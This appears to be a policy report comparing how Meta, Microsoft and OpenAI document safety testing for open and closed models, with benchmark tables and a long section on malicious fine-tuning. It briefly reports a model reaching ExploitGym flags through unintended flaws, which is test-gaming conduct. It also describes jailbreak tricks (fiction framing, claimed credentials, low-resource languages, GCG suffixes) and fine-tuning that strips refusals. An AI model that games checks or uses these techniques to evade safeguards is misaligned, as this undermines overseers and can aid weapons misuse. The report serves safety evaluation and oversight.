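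Many users will run a compressed version of Glimmer, which stores the weights at about 4-bit precision so that the model fits on consumer hardware. Meta reports that average accuracy across 15 benchmarks fell by 0.2% in one compressed version and 1.0% in the other, but it gives no safety scores for either. The small loss in accuracy suggests that compression has little effect on usefulness, but refusal rates could change by a different amount. Running the same harmful requests on the full and compressed models would show whether they do.

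Other companies also rely on Meta's card. NVIDIA offers a trial of the model on its own service, and NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* refers readers to Meta's card. Gaps in the card can therefore affect people who never download the model.

### The shared chemical and biological tests

Meta gave Glimmer six tests that it had also given Muse Spark. Its results for the open-weight Kimi K3 help put both in context.

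| Test | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 37.0% | 49.7% | 48.0% |
| MBCT | 41.5% | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| HPCT | 52.3% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| WMDP-Bio | 86.5% | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| WMDP-Chem | 75.2% | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 87.3% | 81.9% |

Glimmer did worse than Muse Spark on every test, which supports Meta's claim that it is the less capable model. The gap ranges from 12.9 percentage points on MBCT to 1.9 on WMDP-Bio. On ProtocolQA, Glimmer beat the score that Meta reported for GPT-5.4. Calling Glimmer "weaker" leaves out this variation, and an attacker may need only the skills in which the two models are close.

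As with Gemma, these scores do not show that Glimmer is dangerous. The bottleneck tests measure abilities closer to what an attacker would need. Meta says it ran these tests on Glimmer too and again arrived at "moderate or lower", but the card omits the scores. Meta had published Muse Spark's scores, so including Glimmer's would have let readers see how far Glimmer fell below Muse Spark, the "high risk" model, on the most relevant evidence.

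Meta also argues that Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats because it is about as capable as other open models of its size and weaker than larger ones. Kimi K3's results support this, since it beat Glimmer on all six tests. But they also make the argument less reassuring, because Kimi K3's weights are already public and it seems to have roughly as much knowledge as Muse Spark, which Meta considered "high risk" without safeguards. Kimi K3 averaged 70.3% over the six tests and Muse Spark 70.2%, though a simple average of such different tests is crude and the scores come from separate documents.

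### Whether "weaker overall" is enough

Meta did not test Glimmer for cybersecurity or loss of control. It inferred "moderate or lower" ratings because Glimmer is "broadly weaker" than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received that rating in both areas. This inference holds only if Muse Spark's limited ability would have earned it the same ratings without safeguards, and if Glimmer remains weaker than Muse Spark even after an attacker retrains it.

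The first condition seems to hold for cybersecurity. Meta based Muse Spark's rating on a "substantial gap" between the model's hacking ability and the ability required in Meta's threat scenarios. Meta describes the model's refusals and the company's monitoring as additional protection. Glimmer's users can remove the refusals and avoid the monitoring, but this would not undermine a rating that depends mainly on ability.

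The second condition is less certain because Meta gives no hacking score for Glimmer. Meta built Glimmer specifically for agents, and it scored 76.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, and 51.7% on a set of computer terminal tasks. The Decoder reported that when Meta launched Muse Spark in April, four months before Glimmer, it acknowledged that Muse Spark had weaknesses in coding and long agentic tasks. Glimmer may have much less knowledge than Muse Spark and still be close to it in hacking ability, particularly after further training on that skill.

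It is also hard to judge from the CyBench figure how far Muse Spark was below Meta's 75% cutoff. The 65.4% is for single attempts, but Meta's framework allows ten, which would presumably raise the score. Muse Spark's low rating therefore probably depended more on its failures in harder challenges, and a Glimmer score on those tests would have been the most informative. CyBench has only 40 challenges, so running it on Glimmer would have been an easy first check.

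General weakness supports part of the loss-of-control rating, because a model that is worse at long research projects is less likely to speed up AI development beyond what people can evaluate. But Meta based Muse Spark's rating on its behaviour as well as its abilities, and a smaller model does not necessarily behave better. Glimmer may have acquired some of Muse Spark's behaviour through distillation, or its additional training may have changed that behaviour, and users can change it again. It would be useful to know whether Glimmer scored closer to 47.7 or to zero on the agentic misalignment test, because Meta recommends it for long agentic tasks that use tools.

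A model that runs on a laptop probably still poses little danger in this area, since it has limited ability to evade anyone. Both of Meta's conclusions about Glimmer may well be right, but they are less certain than the two identical ratings suggest. Only the cybersecurity conclusion follows fairly directly from Muse Spark's results.

Meta also uses training compute to decide whether a small model needs a full report, but this measure may become less helpful. According to Fortune, Meta says its new methods reach the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If so, more small models will be capable without coming near the framework's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the decision will depend even more on comparisons like the one for Glimmer.

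### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is much closer to Muse Spark than Glimmer is. Meta calls it the open-weight version of Muse Spark but doesn't give a version number. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) gives the version as 1.2. If that is right, Muse Spark Open is a later version of the model in the April report and probably more capable. The April results can therefore serve as a rough lower estimate of its knowledge of chemistry and biology, but not as evidence that it is safe to release.

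Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) covers a version between the two. Meta states that the model's capabilities stayed within "moderate or lower" for loss of control, and that several layers of safeguards reduced the remaining risk to this level "across all domains". Since Meta mentions capabilities only for loss of control, it probably needed the safeguards to reach that level in at least one of the other two domains. A low rating for the risk that remains on a closed service does not justify releasing the same weights.

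Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* examined a mode that coordinates several copies of the model as agents, and concluded that it stayed at the same risk levels as ordinary Muse Spark. This is relevant to Muse Spark Open because anyone with enough hardware can coordinate copies of it. However, the report covers an earlier version, and Meta decided how the agents worked together, while outside developers can try other arrangements.

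When Meta released the weights, its safety evidence consisted of a short statement and a model card with detailed results. Meta says in the announcement that the model met its thresholds and that the results show strong safeguards in the areas it measured. It promised a full evaluation report "soon". A separate report on how Meta had run its performance benchmarks was already available, so early users could read more about those methods than about the reasoning behind the safety decision.

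The April report leaves open how a "high risk" model became suitable for open release. Additional safety training is a good explanation only if the training survives an attempt to remove it, and Meta does not say in the announcement whether it tried to remove it. Meta's April framework requires dangerous-skills training before an open release, and the results of that training would be more useful than any refusal score.

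Meta may also have applied a different standard. It said in October that it followed the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It had used the Advanced AI Scaling Framework for Muse Spark and, in August, for Glimmer. The change may be little more than a new name, but "met the thresholds" may not mean the same thing in October as it would have in April.

One reasonable argument for the release does not depend on the safeguards. Kimi K3 is already public and did about as well as the original Muse Spark on the six shared tests, so another model at that level might add little to what attackers can do. Meta made a similar argument for Glimmer. The argument is weaker here because Muse Spark Open is probably better than the April version, and Meta promotes it as the most capable open-weight model from the United States. The more it improves on existing open models, the less Meta can rely on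 them to show that the additional risk is small.

The model's size gives some protection against malicious retraining. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, compared with about 30 billion for Glimmer, and fine-tuning a model usually takes much more memory than running it. A lone attacker with two desktop computers could run the model but would struggle to retrain it in full. However, attackers can rent computers or use methods that need less memory because they change only a small part of a model. Meta points developers to TorchTitan, a tool for further training, and on the day of the release PyTorch announced support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with it. These tools have many legitimate uses, but their availability meant Meta had little reason to treat retraining as unlikely.

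Protection also varies between services. Seven companies and platforms offered Muse Spark Open on launch day, and each can choose its own filters and rules. Users could use results for the model alone, but not results for the model with Meta's filters, to judge what protection to expect from the least restrictive of these services.

### Why Meta opened Muse Spark later

Meta had suggested from the start that it might return to open releases. In April, Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, said the company had "plans to open-source future versions" of the model, The Decoder reported. In October, he said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons but wants to keep offering good open models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, which cites Bloomberg.

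This explains the timing fairly well, since Muse Spark was Meta's most advanced model in April and Muse Wonder had replaced it three days before the open release. It doesn't explain why the weights had become safer to publish, because a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology is just as useful to an attacker after its developer has built a better model. Opening the model did become less risky for Meta's business, because customers who wanted Meta's best model still had to use its service.

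Meta's public reasons for publishing the model are mostly about access. In its announcement, Meta says people should be free to run advanced models wherever they want, including at home. Wang also gave a strategic reason. According to TechCentral.ie, he expects open-source AI to dominate the sector and thinks the centre of its development should remain in the United States. He also welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open. These may be good reasons to accept the risk of publishing a model, but readers still need the test results to judge how large that risk is.

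### What Meta published about Muse Wonder

Muse Wonder shows how Meta documents a closed flagship now that it also releases a closely related open model. Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d’IA « frontier »* reports that Meta ran its risk assessment on Muse Wonder Full, the stronger of the series' two versions. As with the original Muse Spark, Meta could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same finding from the model card.

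Meta responded with dedicated safety training and classifiers, separate models that check for dangerous requests or answers. With these safeguards, it rated the risk "moderate or lower" in every area it assessed.

The card also gives details that help readers interpret a cybersecurity result. In ExploitGym, a model has to use a particular security flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Muse Wonder Full retrieved 92 flags. Meta then checked the model's work with the help of two other AI models and found that it had used the intended flaw for only 21 of them, Clubic reports. It got the other 71 by exploiting different flaws. Counting only the 21 would follow the test's rules more strictly, but an attacker would not care which flaw worked.

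Meta released Muse Wonder, like Muse Spark Open, with a model card and a promise of a full safety report soon (*Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, 2026), so its closed flagship also lacked a full report at launch. The delay matters less for Muse Wonder because Meta still controls access to it. Meta also seems to apply Wonder Full's assessment to the smaller Muse Wonder. This inference is safer than the one for Glimmer because customers cannot retrain Muse Wonder without Meta's permission or run it without Meta's safeguards.

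## Microsoft: Phi compared with its closed MAI models

Of the language models Microsoft trained itself, the closed MAI-Thinking-1 has the most detailed safety documentation. The open-weight Phi-4 has less, and Microsoft's closed coding models have the least, with no safety scores. Microsoft has not published a test of how much any of these models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

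Microsoft's own MAI models are a fairer comparison for Phi than GPT-5, which OpenAI developed. Microsoft's products have long relied on outside models, so someone using its Copilot assistant may be talking to an OpenAI model, whose main safety document is OpenAI's system card.

The MAI line is fairly new. An October 2025 agreement allows Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with new partners, according to The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*. Microsoft also keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Exame's *Microsoft lança IA própria para programar e disputa preço* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced OpenAI's GPT-6.2 for its Foundry platform at the same event as its own new coding models.

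### Which models are current

Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, is still the basis of the Phi family. To make Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft trained Phi-4 further on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. The newest Phi model appears to be Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which also accepts images. Microsoft released it in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026).

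Microsoft announced its first in-house MAI language model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025 (Albergotti, *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, 2025). MAI-Thinking-1 followed in June 2026 as a private preview, according to *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* (The Free Press Journal, 2026). It was still the reasoning model on Microsoft AI's website in November. That month, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026) introduced MAI Code 2, MAI Code 2 Flash and MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which succeeded models three to six months old.

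Not every MAI model is closed. Microsoft made MAI-DS-R1 by training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on topics it had avoided, and the result is still available to download. According to *MAI (Microsoft)*, an unofficial reference page on systems-analysis.ru, Microsoft retired its own hosted version in February 2026. MAI-DS-R1 is a poor match for Phi or MAI-Thinking-1 because another company trained the underlying model.

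Phi-4 and MAI-Thinking-1 are also far apart in scale. Using the approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, Microsoft needed about

6 × 14 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 8 × 10^23 operations for Phi-4

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations for MAI-Thinking-1

The second figure leaves out reinforcement learning, so the total is closer to the EU's threshold of 10^25 and could exceed it. These grounds alone would make a longer safety document for MAI-Thinking-1 reasonable.

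### Phi's cycle of testing and retraining

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes Phi's safety training method, which Microsoft calls a "break-fix" cycle. The developers collect examples of harmful requests and suitable answers, train the model on them and run safety benchmarks. They then give the model to Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group that works independently of the safety training team. The developers use the failures it finds to help decide what the next round of training should cover.

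The red team tested Phi-3 for problems with phishing and cybersecurity, bias, hate speech, sexual content, violence and current events. It took these categories from Microsoft's company-wide standard, so they did not always match those in the training data. This mismatch is a strength, because a model trained to refuse one set of requests may still fail on requests its developers did not think of.

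The benchmarks are less independent because Microsoft used them to compare release candidates throughout the process and then reported the final model's results on them. If a team keeps the candidate that scores best, part of that score may be luck, which would make the published figure slightly too good. A separate set of prompts held back until the end would avoid this.

Microsoft kept the main parts of the cycle for Phi-4. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) compares scores for Phi-4, Phi-3 and other small open models on how well they stick to information they are given, how often they reproduce copyrighted text, whether they continue or summarize harmful content, and how often jailbreaks work. The AI Red Team also tested Phi-4 for two weeks, acting as both ordinary and hostile users. It found the model similar to Phi-3 overall but identified several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed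 with more training. In its account of the exercise, Microsoft doesn't name these behaviours or report how common they were before and after the extra training.

One of the red team's tests fits a closed model better than an open one. The team used GCG, which searches for strings of text that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The strings it developed on phi-3-medium did not work on Phi-4. But GCG relies on a model's internal calculations, which anyone who downloads Phi-4 can access. They can run the search on Phi-4 itself, which is probably more effective than reusing strings from another model. Microsoft acknowledges that Phi-4 needed further red-teaming across more scenarios and types of harm.

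For Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft again describes safety training, automated tests and an AI Red Team exercise. Microsoft had to repeat this work because additional training can unintentionally weaken refusals, as happened with gpt-oss-safeguard.

### The same cycle at a larger scale

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report of more than 100 pages, describes a safety process much like Phi's. Over fifteen rounds, safety researchers and hired testers tried more than 2,170 attack scenarios in 25 policy areas, usually in conversations of five to ten turns. Microsoft added their findings to the training data as testing continued. Many of the successful attacks used a few recurring tricks, such as presenting a request as fiction or claiming a professional qualification.

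The AI Red Team and outside firms separately tested the model and found it vulnerable to attacks that another program keeps refining until one works. It also answered some requests in Yoruba, Telugu, Khmer and other languages that it reliably refused in English. Microsoft trained the model further on both problems. It reports a large improvement on the first and says it closed a significant part of the gap on the second, with more work to do on less common languages. These details are more useful to a customer than Phi-4's "several risky behaviors", because a company serving Telugu speakers would know to run its own tests.

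Microsoft also gives more detail about how it trained the model to refuse. During reinforcement learning, an unsafe answer got the lowest possible reward, however well written it was. This rule mattered because, in one check, the model that rates general quality gave a score of at least 3 to 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft's policies.

Microsoft tested MAI-Thinking-1 with about 9,500 jailbreak prompts. One-step attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, combinations of techniques 17.6%, and attacks that adapt to the model's replies 26.8%. These rates are close to those for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figures for rival models include their providers' filters, which may put MAI-Thinking-1 at a disadvantage. Microsoft doesn't break the results down by subject, so readers can't tell whether the successful adaptive attacks produced mildly offensive text or instructions for a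 weapon.

Microsoft reports that attack success in its priority areas fell by roughly 22% during development, and by about 44% for jailbreaks. It omits the starting rates, so these figures are hard to interpret. Google's claims about Gemma 4 have the same problem. Microsoft's internal testers also did not test the model's use of tools as an agent, although the company trained it for agentic coding.

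The report is unusually open about the standard a candidate must meet. Microsoft compares how its recently trained versions trade off safety, unnecessary refusals and quality, and sets the standard at a point among the best combinations. A candidate must also do at least as well as the previous accepted release. Microsoft argues that a moving standard keeps up with what is achievable, while a fixed one would become outdated. This approach is sensible for deciding which version to release, but less helpful for deciding whether to release any of them, because the best version available could still be too risky.

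### Coding and cybersecurity models

MAI-Thinking-1 also has a model card, but it adds almost no information. For six fields, including the acceptable use policy and supported languages, Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* states only that the provider has not supplied the information. The card refers readers to the technical report for safety information.

The coding models have no such report. Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) names three sets of cybersecurity and secure-coding tests but gives no results for any of them. Microsoft says it ran further safety tests on the service with filters on, but it doesn't give those results either. The safety paragraph in Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026), from August, is nearly identical, even though the new version could accept images and its score on a set of computer terminal tasks had risen from 51.7% to 62.9%.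 Both cards include full tables of coding scores.

Microsoft built the coding models from a copy of MAI-Thinking-1 taken before the reinforcement learning that taught that model to refuse, and gave them their own safety training. MAI-Thinking-1's jailbreak rates above are therefore very weak evidence of what the coding models' missing results would be.

Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) is better. The model finds and repairs security flaws, and Microsoft limited it to approved customers using a single product. It reports scores on four outside cybersecurity benchmarks, including zero successes on ExploitGym. It also describes an AI Red Team assessment in four parts:

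- tests of abilities such as writing malware and developing complete exploits
- automated attacks drawing on more than a million jailbreak conversations
- hands-on work by security experts in realistic settings
- a review by an unnamed outside party, which found no critical problems

Microsoft publishes no scores from the first three parts. The zero on ExploitGym is also hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to write exploits or may have declined to. Microsoft ran its benchmarks on the release version, which it had trained to avoid offensive work and to be cautious about unclear requests. Testing a version without refusal training would have distinguished the two explanations. The distinction matters more now that Microsoft plans to license MAI weights to selected customers for fine-tuning.

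### Which line is better documented

| Question | Phi-4 | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Code-1-Flash and 1.1-Flash | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks have numerical results? | Harmful content, jailbreaks, copyrighted text, unsupported claims | Refusals, jailbreaks, insecure code, honesty | None | Cybersecurity ability |
| Which version did Microsoft test? | Versions with safety training | Versions throughout development, including the final candidate | For some tests, the service with filters; otherwise not stated | The release version, alone and inside Microsoft's product |
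| Is the method clear enough to interpret the result? | Partly: the red team's findings have no rates | Mostly: it includes prompt counts, attack types and grading methods, but some improvements lack a baseline | No | Partly: the benchmarks have scores, the red team's own tests do not |
| Does Microsoft explain the release decision? | Only indirectly, through the problems it fixed | Partly: it explains the bar, but not why passing it is safe enough | Only in general terms | Partly: it cites restricted access and cautious settings |

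Microsoft's open Phi family is not better documented as a whole than its closed MAI family, even though Phi began as a research project and researchers publish papers. Phi's documentation is much better than that of the MAI coding models, but MAI-Thinking-1's report is clearly more informative than Phi-4's. The eighteen months between those two reports may account for some of the difference. Age does not explain the coding models' weaker documentation, because their cards came out in the same summer as the MAI-Thinking-1 report. How well Microsoft documents a model seems to depend more on whether it writes a technical report than on whether it releases the weights.

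### No published results for the most severe risks

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) finds that the Phi-4 report includes safety results, but none for CBRN risks. Phi-4 came out two months before Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework, so the framework's tests did not yet formally apply. This timing does not explain why no CBRN results appear to be public for the later Phi models either.

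For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft states that structured tests of dangerous capabilities were "out of scope for this release". It does report CBRN results from its refusal tests, which measure the model's refusals rather than its knowledge. On CBRN, the model had one of its largest advantages over Claude Sonnet 4.6 in balancing safety and helpfulness.

MAI-Thinking-1 scored 84.2% on GPQA Diamond, and MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small coding model, scored 84.6%. By comparison, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had put through biology tests and adversarial fine-tuning, scored 80.1%. General science scores are a weak guide to weapons risk, and because MAI-Thinking-1 is closed, Microsoft could respond to a problem in ways OpenAI could not with gpt-oss. Still, the scores make it hard to argue that MAI-Thinking-1 was too weak to be worth testing.

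The framework describes suitable tests. In the February 2026 version, Microsoft says it takes advice from outside experts and models the risk for each high-risk capability it tracks, to identify likely attackers and the technical obstacles they face. Microsoft may have decided that MAI-Thinking-1 did not need this work, since the framework reserves deeper assessment for models with frontier-level ability. If so, it could have published that decision, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash comes closest to having dangerous-capability results, but Microsoft doesn't mention the framework in the model's card or give the risk classification it promises in the framework.

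Microsoft's annual *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) does not seem to fill this gap. It describes work across the company, including evaluation partnerships with government AI institutes in the United States and elsewhere and a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities. This suggests that Microsoft has the expertise to test for severe risks. But a customer deciding whether to use Phi-4-reasoning or MAI-Thinking-1 needs the results for that model, preferably on the day of its release, and an annual company-wide report is a poor place to publish them.

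## Testing what an open model can become after others alter it

Even full test results for the released version of an open-weight model can be a poor guide to what it can do after someone alters it. For example, OpenAI's released gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy beat the experts' score of about 20%. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and call the method malicious fine-tuning.

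### Why refusal scores are not enough

An attacker can remove a model's refusals without making it less capable. When OpenAI rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, the model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0% and it kept its general science ability. Two open models that refuse 99% and 60% of harmful requests could therefore be equally compliant after an attacker retrains them.

Wallace and colleagues criticize the documents for early Gemma models and Llama 3 for using the released models' refusals to estimate how much harm the models could do. The criticism is a little unfair to Meta, which also ran uplift studies on Llama 3, though those studies tested the released version too.

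Refusals can also weaken without an attacker. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's safety training. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own documents might end up with weaker refusals than the developer reported, so it would have to repeat the refusal tests.

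Developers of closed models seldom need to test them with malicious fine-tuning, because users can't train new skills into the weights unless the developer lets them. Users can try to get around refusals with prompts, but a helpful-only copy gives a good idea of what the most successful of them could obtain. Testing altered weights would still be useful where the developer allows fine-tuning, as Microsoft does for some customers of its MAI models, or where a thief could fine-tune stolen weights.

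### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To imitate this attacker, OpenAI used its most effective training methods on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b.

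Few criminals have these resources, but Tse and colleagues note that anyone who has altered a model can pass it on to many others. A single well-funded group could therefore supply novices who could never have done the training themselves. This matters because OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about meaningful help to novices.

OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing requests and to become more capable in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used specialized questions and a web browser, and the cybersecurity training used hacking challenges. OpenAI did not train the model further in AI research, but it tested a version without refusals in that area. Wallace and colleagues published only a general account of their methods and kept the altered weights private.

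### Biology results

OpenAI compared the altered model with a helpful-only version of its closed o3 and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). It also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology. The tests covered work with pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology problems and rare expert knowledge.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
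|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About level | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing; OpenAI did not test the other two |

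The malicious training raised many scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at biology. But the model remained worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had created training material specifically for this weakness. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help either.

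OpenAI also tested whether its choice of training data had made gpt-oss safer. It had roughly halved some biology-related material in the model's original training data, but had not made the same cut for o4-mini. After OpenAI trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that the cut achieved little, and that an attacker may not gain much quickly by putting the material back. The second conclusion is less secure, because halving a subject's share of the data is very different from removing it, and they list training on the filtered documents as a possible source of further gains.

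### Cybersecurity results

The hacking training had very little effect. The altered model's small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two changes that helped most in biology, could do almost nothing to improve the cybersecurity results. gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests. It did not use browsing in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI tried several other ways to improve the results, and none added more than four percentage points.

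Attackers can also simply try again. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

success rate after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success in one attempt and α allows for attempts that resemble each other. If α is 1, every attempt is independent. If α were 0.5, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones, since the square root of 367 is about 19. From the fitted curve, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones.

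They call this a naive estimate, and it extrapolates a long way, but it shows why the setting matters. Someone searching public source code for flaws on their own computers could make hundreds of attempts, while someone attacking a live network would risk detection with each one.

### Whether staying below o3 was enough

The first part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was that even the altered model was below High. OpenAI based this on the altered model staying below o3, which it had already judged to be below High in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues' results contributed to the release decision but did not alone determine the model's official risk level.

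The claim about o3 is sound for cybersecurity, because o3 did at least as well on every test and OpenAI considered o3 well below High.

The case that the altered gpt-oss stayed below High is weaker for biology. The altered model did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests but about as well on SecureBio's, so "no better than o3 overall" would be more accurate than "below o3". And o3 was probably close to the threshold, since OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High when its biology scores were similar to o3's, and had done the same with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The margin below High had to be large enough to allow for everything the study might have missed, and it seems to have been small.

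The tests also show only indirectly whether a model reaches the High threshold. OpenAI defines High by what a novice could achieve with the model's help, but no novices took part in the study. Most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in an attack. The scores might overstate the danger if novices could not carry out the model's advice, or understate it if they needed help with only one or two steps.

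Showing that an open model is no more capable than a closed one places it below the threshold only if the closed model is below the threshold too. OpenAI's flagships have since been at High or Critical levels, so a new open model could be weaker than all of them and still be dangerous. This is more likely now that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes. An older model such as o3 could still be useful for comparison if OpenAI still thinks o3's original rating was right.

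### How much gpt-oss added to existing open models

The second part of OpenAI's case is about marginal risk, the extra harm a release makes possible given what attackers can already obtain. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another protects few people and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

OpenAI's comparison was cautious in that it probably overestimated the lead of the altered gpt-oss. OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, which could also have improved with such training. When OpenAI compared the released gpt-oss without browsing, which is a fairer match, another open model already scored as high or nearly as high on most biology tests.

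TroubleshootingBench was the exception, with both the released and the altered gpt-oss doing significantly better than the open rivals. This test is one of the more informative ones because models can't rely on published answers, and it is where gpt-oss added the most over those rivals. The difference is the best evidence against the claim that releasing gpt-oss changed almost nothing, though it does not make the model dangerous.

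Models with equal scores can pose different risks. Wallace and colleagues mention two relevant factors, how easily people can run and fine-tune a model and how often it hallucinates. gpt-oss-120b is cheap to run for its ability, which could bring that ability to more attackers. But it also gives many wrong answers to factual questions, and a novice would struggle to spot them.

A bigger problem is that small additions accumulate. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test of dangerous knowledge and each new release adds four points. Every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but after five releases the best score would be 60%. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. In OpenAI's case for gpt-oss, the comparison with o3 addressed absolute risk, and the marginal argument would have been much weaker without it.

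This may already have happened in biology and chemistry, where Kimi K3 scored about as well as Muse Spark. The shared tests alone can't show whether Kimi K3 deserved the same "high risk" rating, but if it did, a developer could use the marginal argument to justify releasing another high-risk model. That release would add little risk on the day it happened, but the next developer could then use the same argument to release a slightly riskier model. Only a fixed limit on absolute risk would prevent that.

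### Attackers with more time and better tools

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the methods of mid-2025, but attackers can keep working on the same weights for years. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the model's full potential because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple and they did no additional pre-training. If computing costs fall, more people could afford a project that cost millions in 2025.

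The cybersecurity result seems likely to become outdated sooner than the biology one. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a basic browser or terminal, but newer agent software can keep track of progress and divide work between several copies of a model. Such software could help with the problems that held gpt-oss back, including poor time management and abandoned approaches. It requires no change to the weights, so even an attacker who cannot train models could benefit. The biology result depends more on the model's knowledge, although better search tools could supply some of what is missing.

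A good reply to part of this objection is that attackers with better methods will probably apply them to the best open model available, and newer models are stronger than gpt-oss. The additional risk from gpt-oss therefore shrinks as it is overtaken, even if its absolute abilities are greater than OpenAI estimated. But this reply doesn't help a developer releasing the strongest open model of its day, who should allow for future improvements in attackers' methods, for instance by requiring a larger margin below the threshold or by repeating the tests when better tools appear. Repeating the tests can't undo a release, but it would warn governments and other defenders.

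### Which other developers report such a test

In the table, "present" means the developer reports testing weights it had altered to make the model more dangerous. "Absent" means the developer's own account shows it ran no such test. "Not disclosed" means the documents named contain no sign of such a test, though the developer may have run one.

| Model | Malicious fine-tuning test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
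| gpt-oss-120b | Present for biology and cybersecurity | OpenAI's study and model card |
| gpt-oss-20b | Not disclosed | OpenAI describes malicious training only of the larger model |
| Gemma 4 | Not disclosed | Google's model card and technical report |
| Phi-4 | Not disclosed | Microsoft's technical report describes attacks through prompts |
| Muse Glimmer | Not disclosed for chemistry and biology; absent for cybersecurity and loss of control | Meta's model card, which gives inferred ratings in the last two areas |
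| Muse Spark Open | Not disclosed | Meta's announcement |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management (2026)* similarly concludes that, to its authors' knowledge, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model reported to have undergone this kind of test before release. That claim predates Muse Spark Open and covers only frontier models, which arguably excludes Gemma 4 and Phi-4.

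The missing results matter most for Muse Spark Open, because Meta rated the original Muse Spark "high risk" without safeguards. Meta may well have run the test, since its April framework calls for one. If so, Meta should publish the results in the model card or the full report it promised, and say how much training the safeguards survived.

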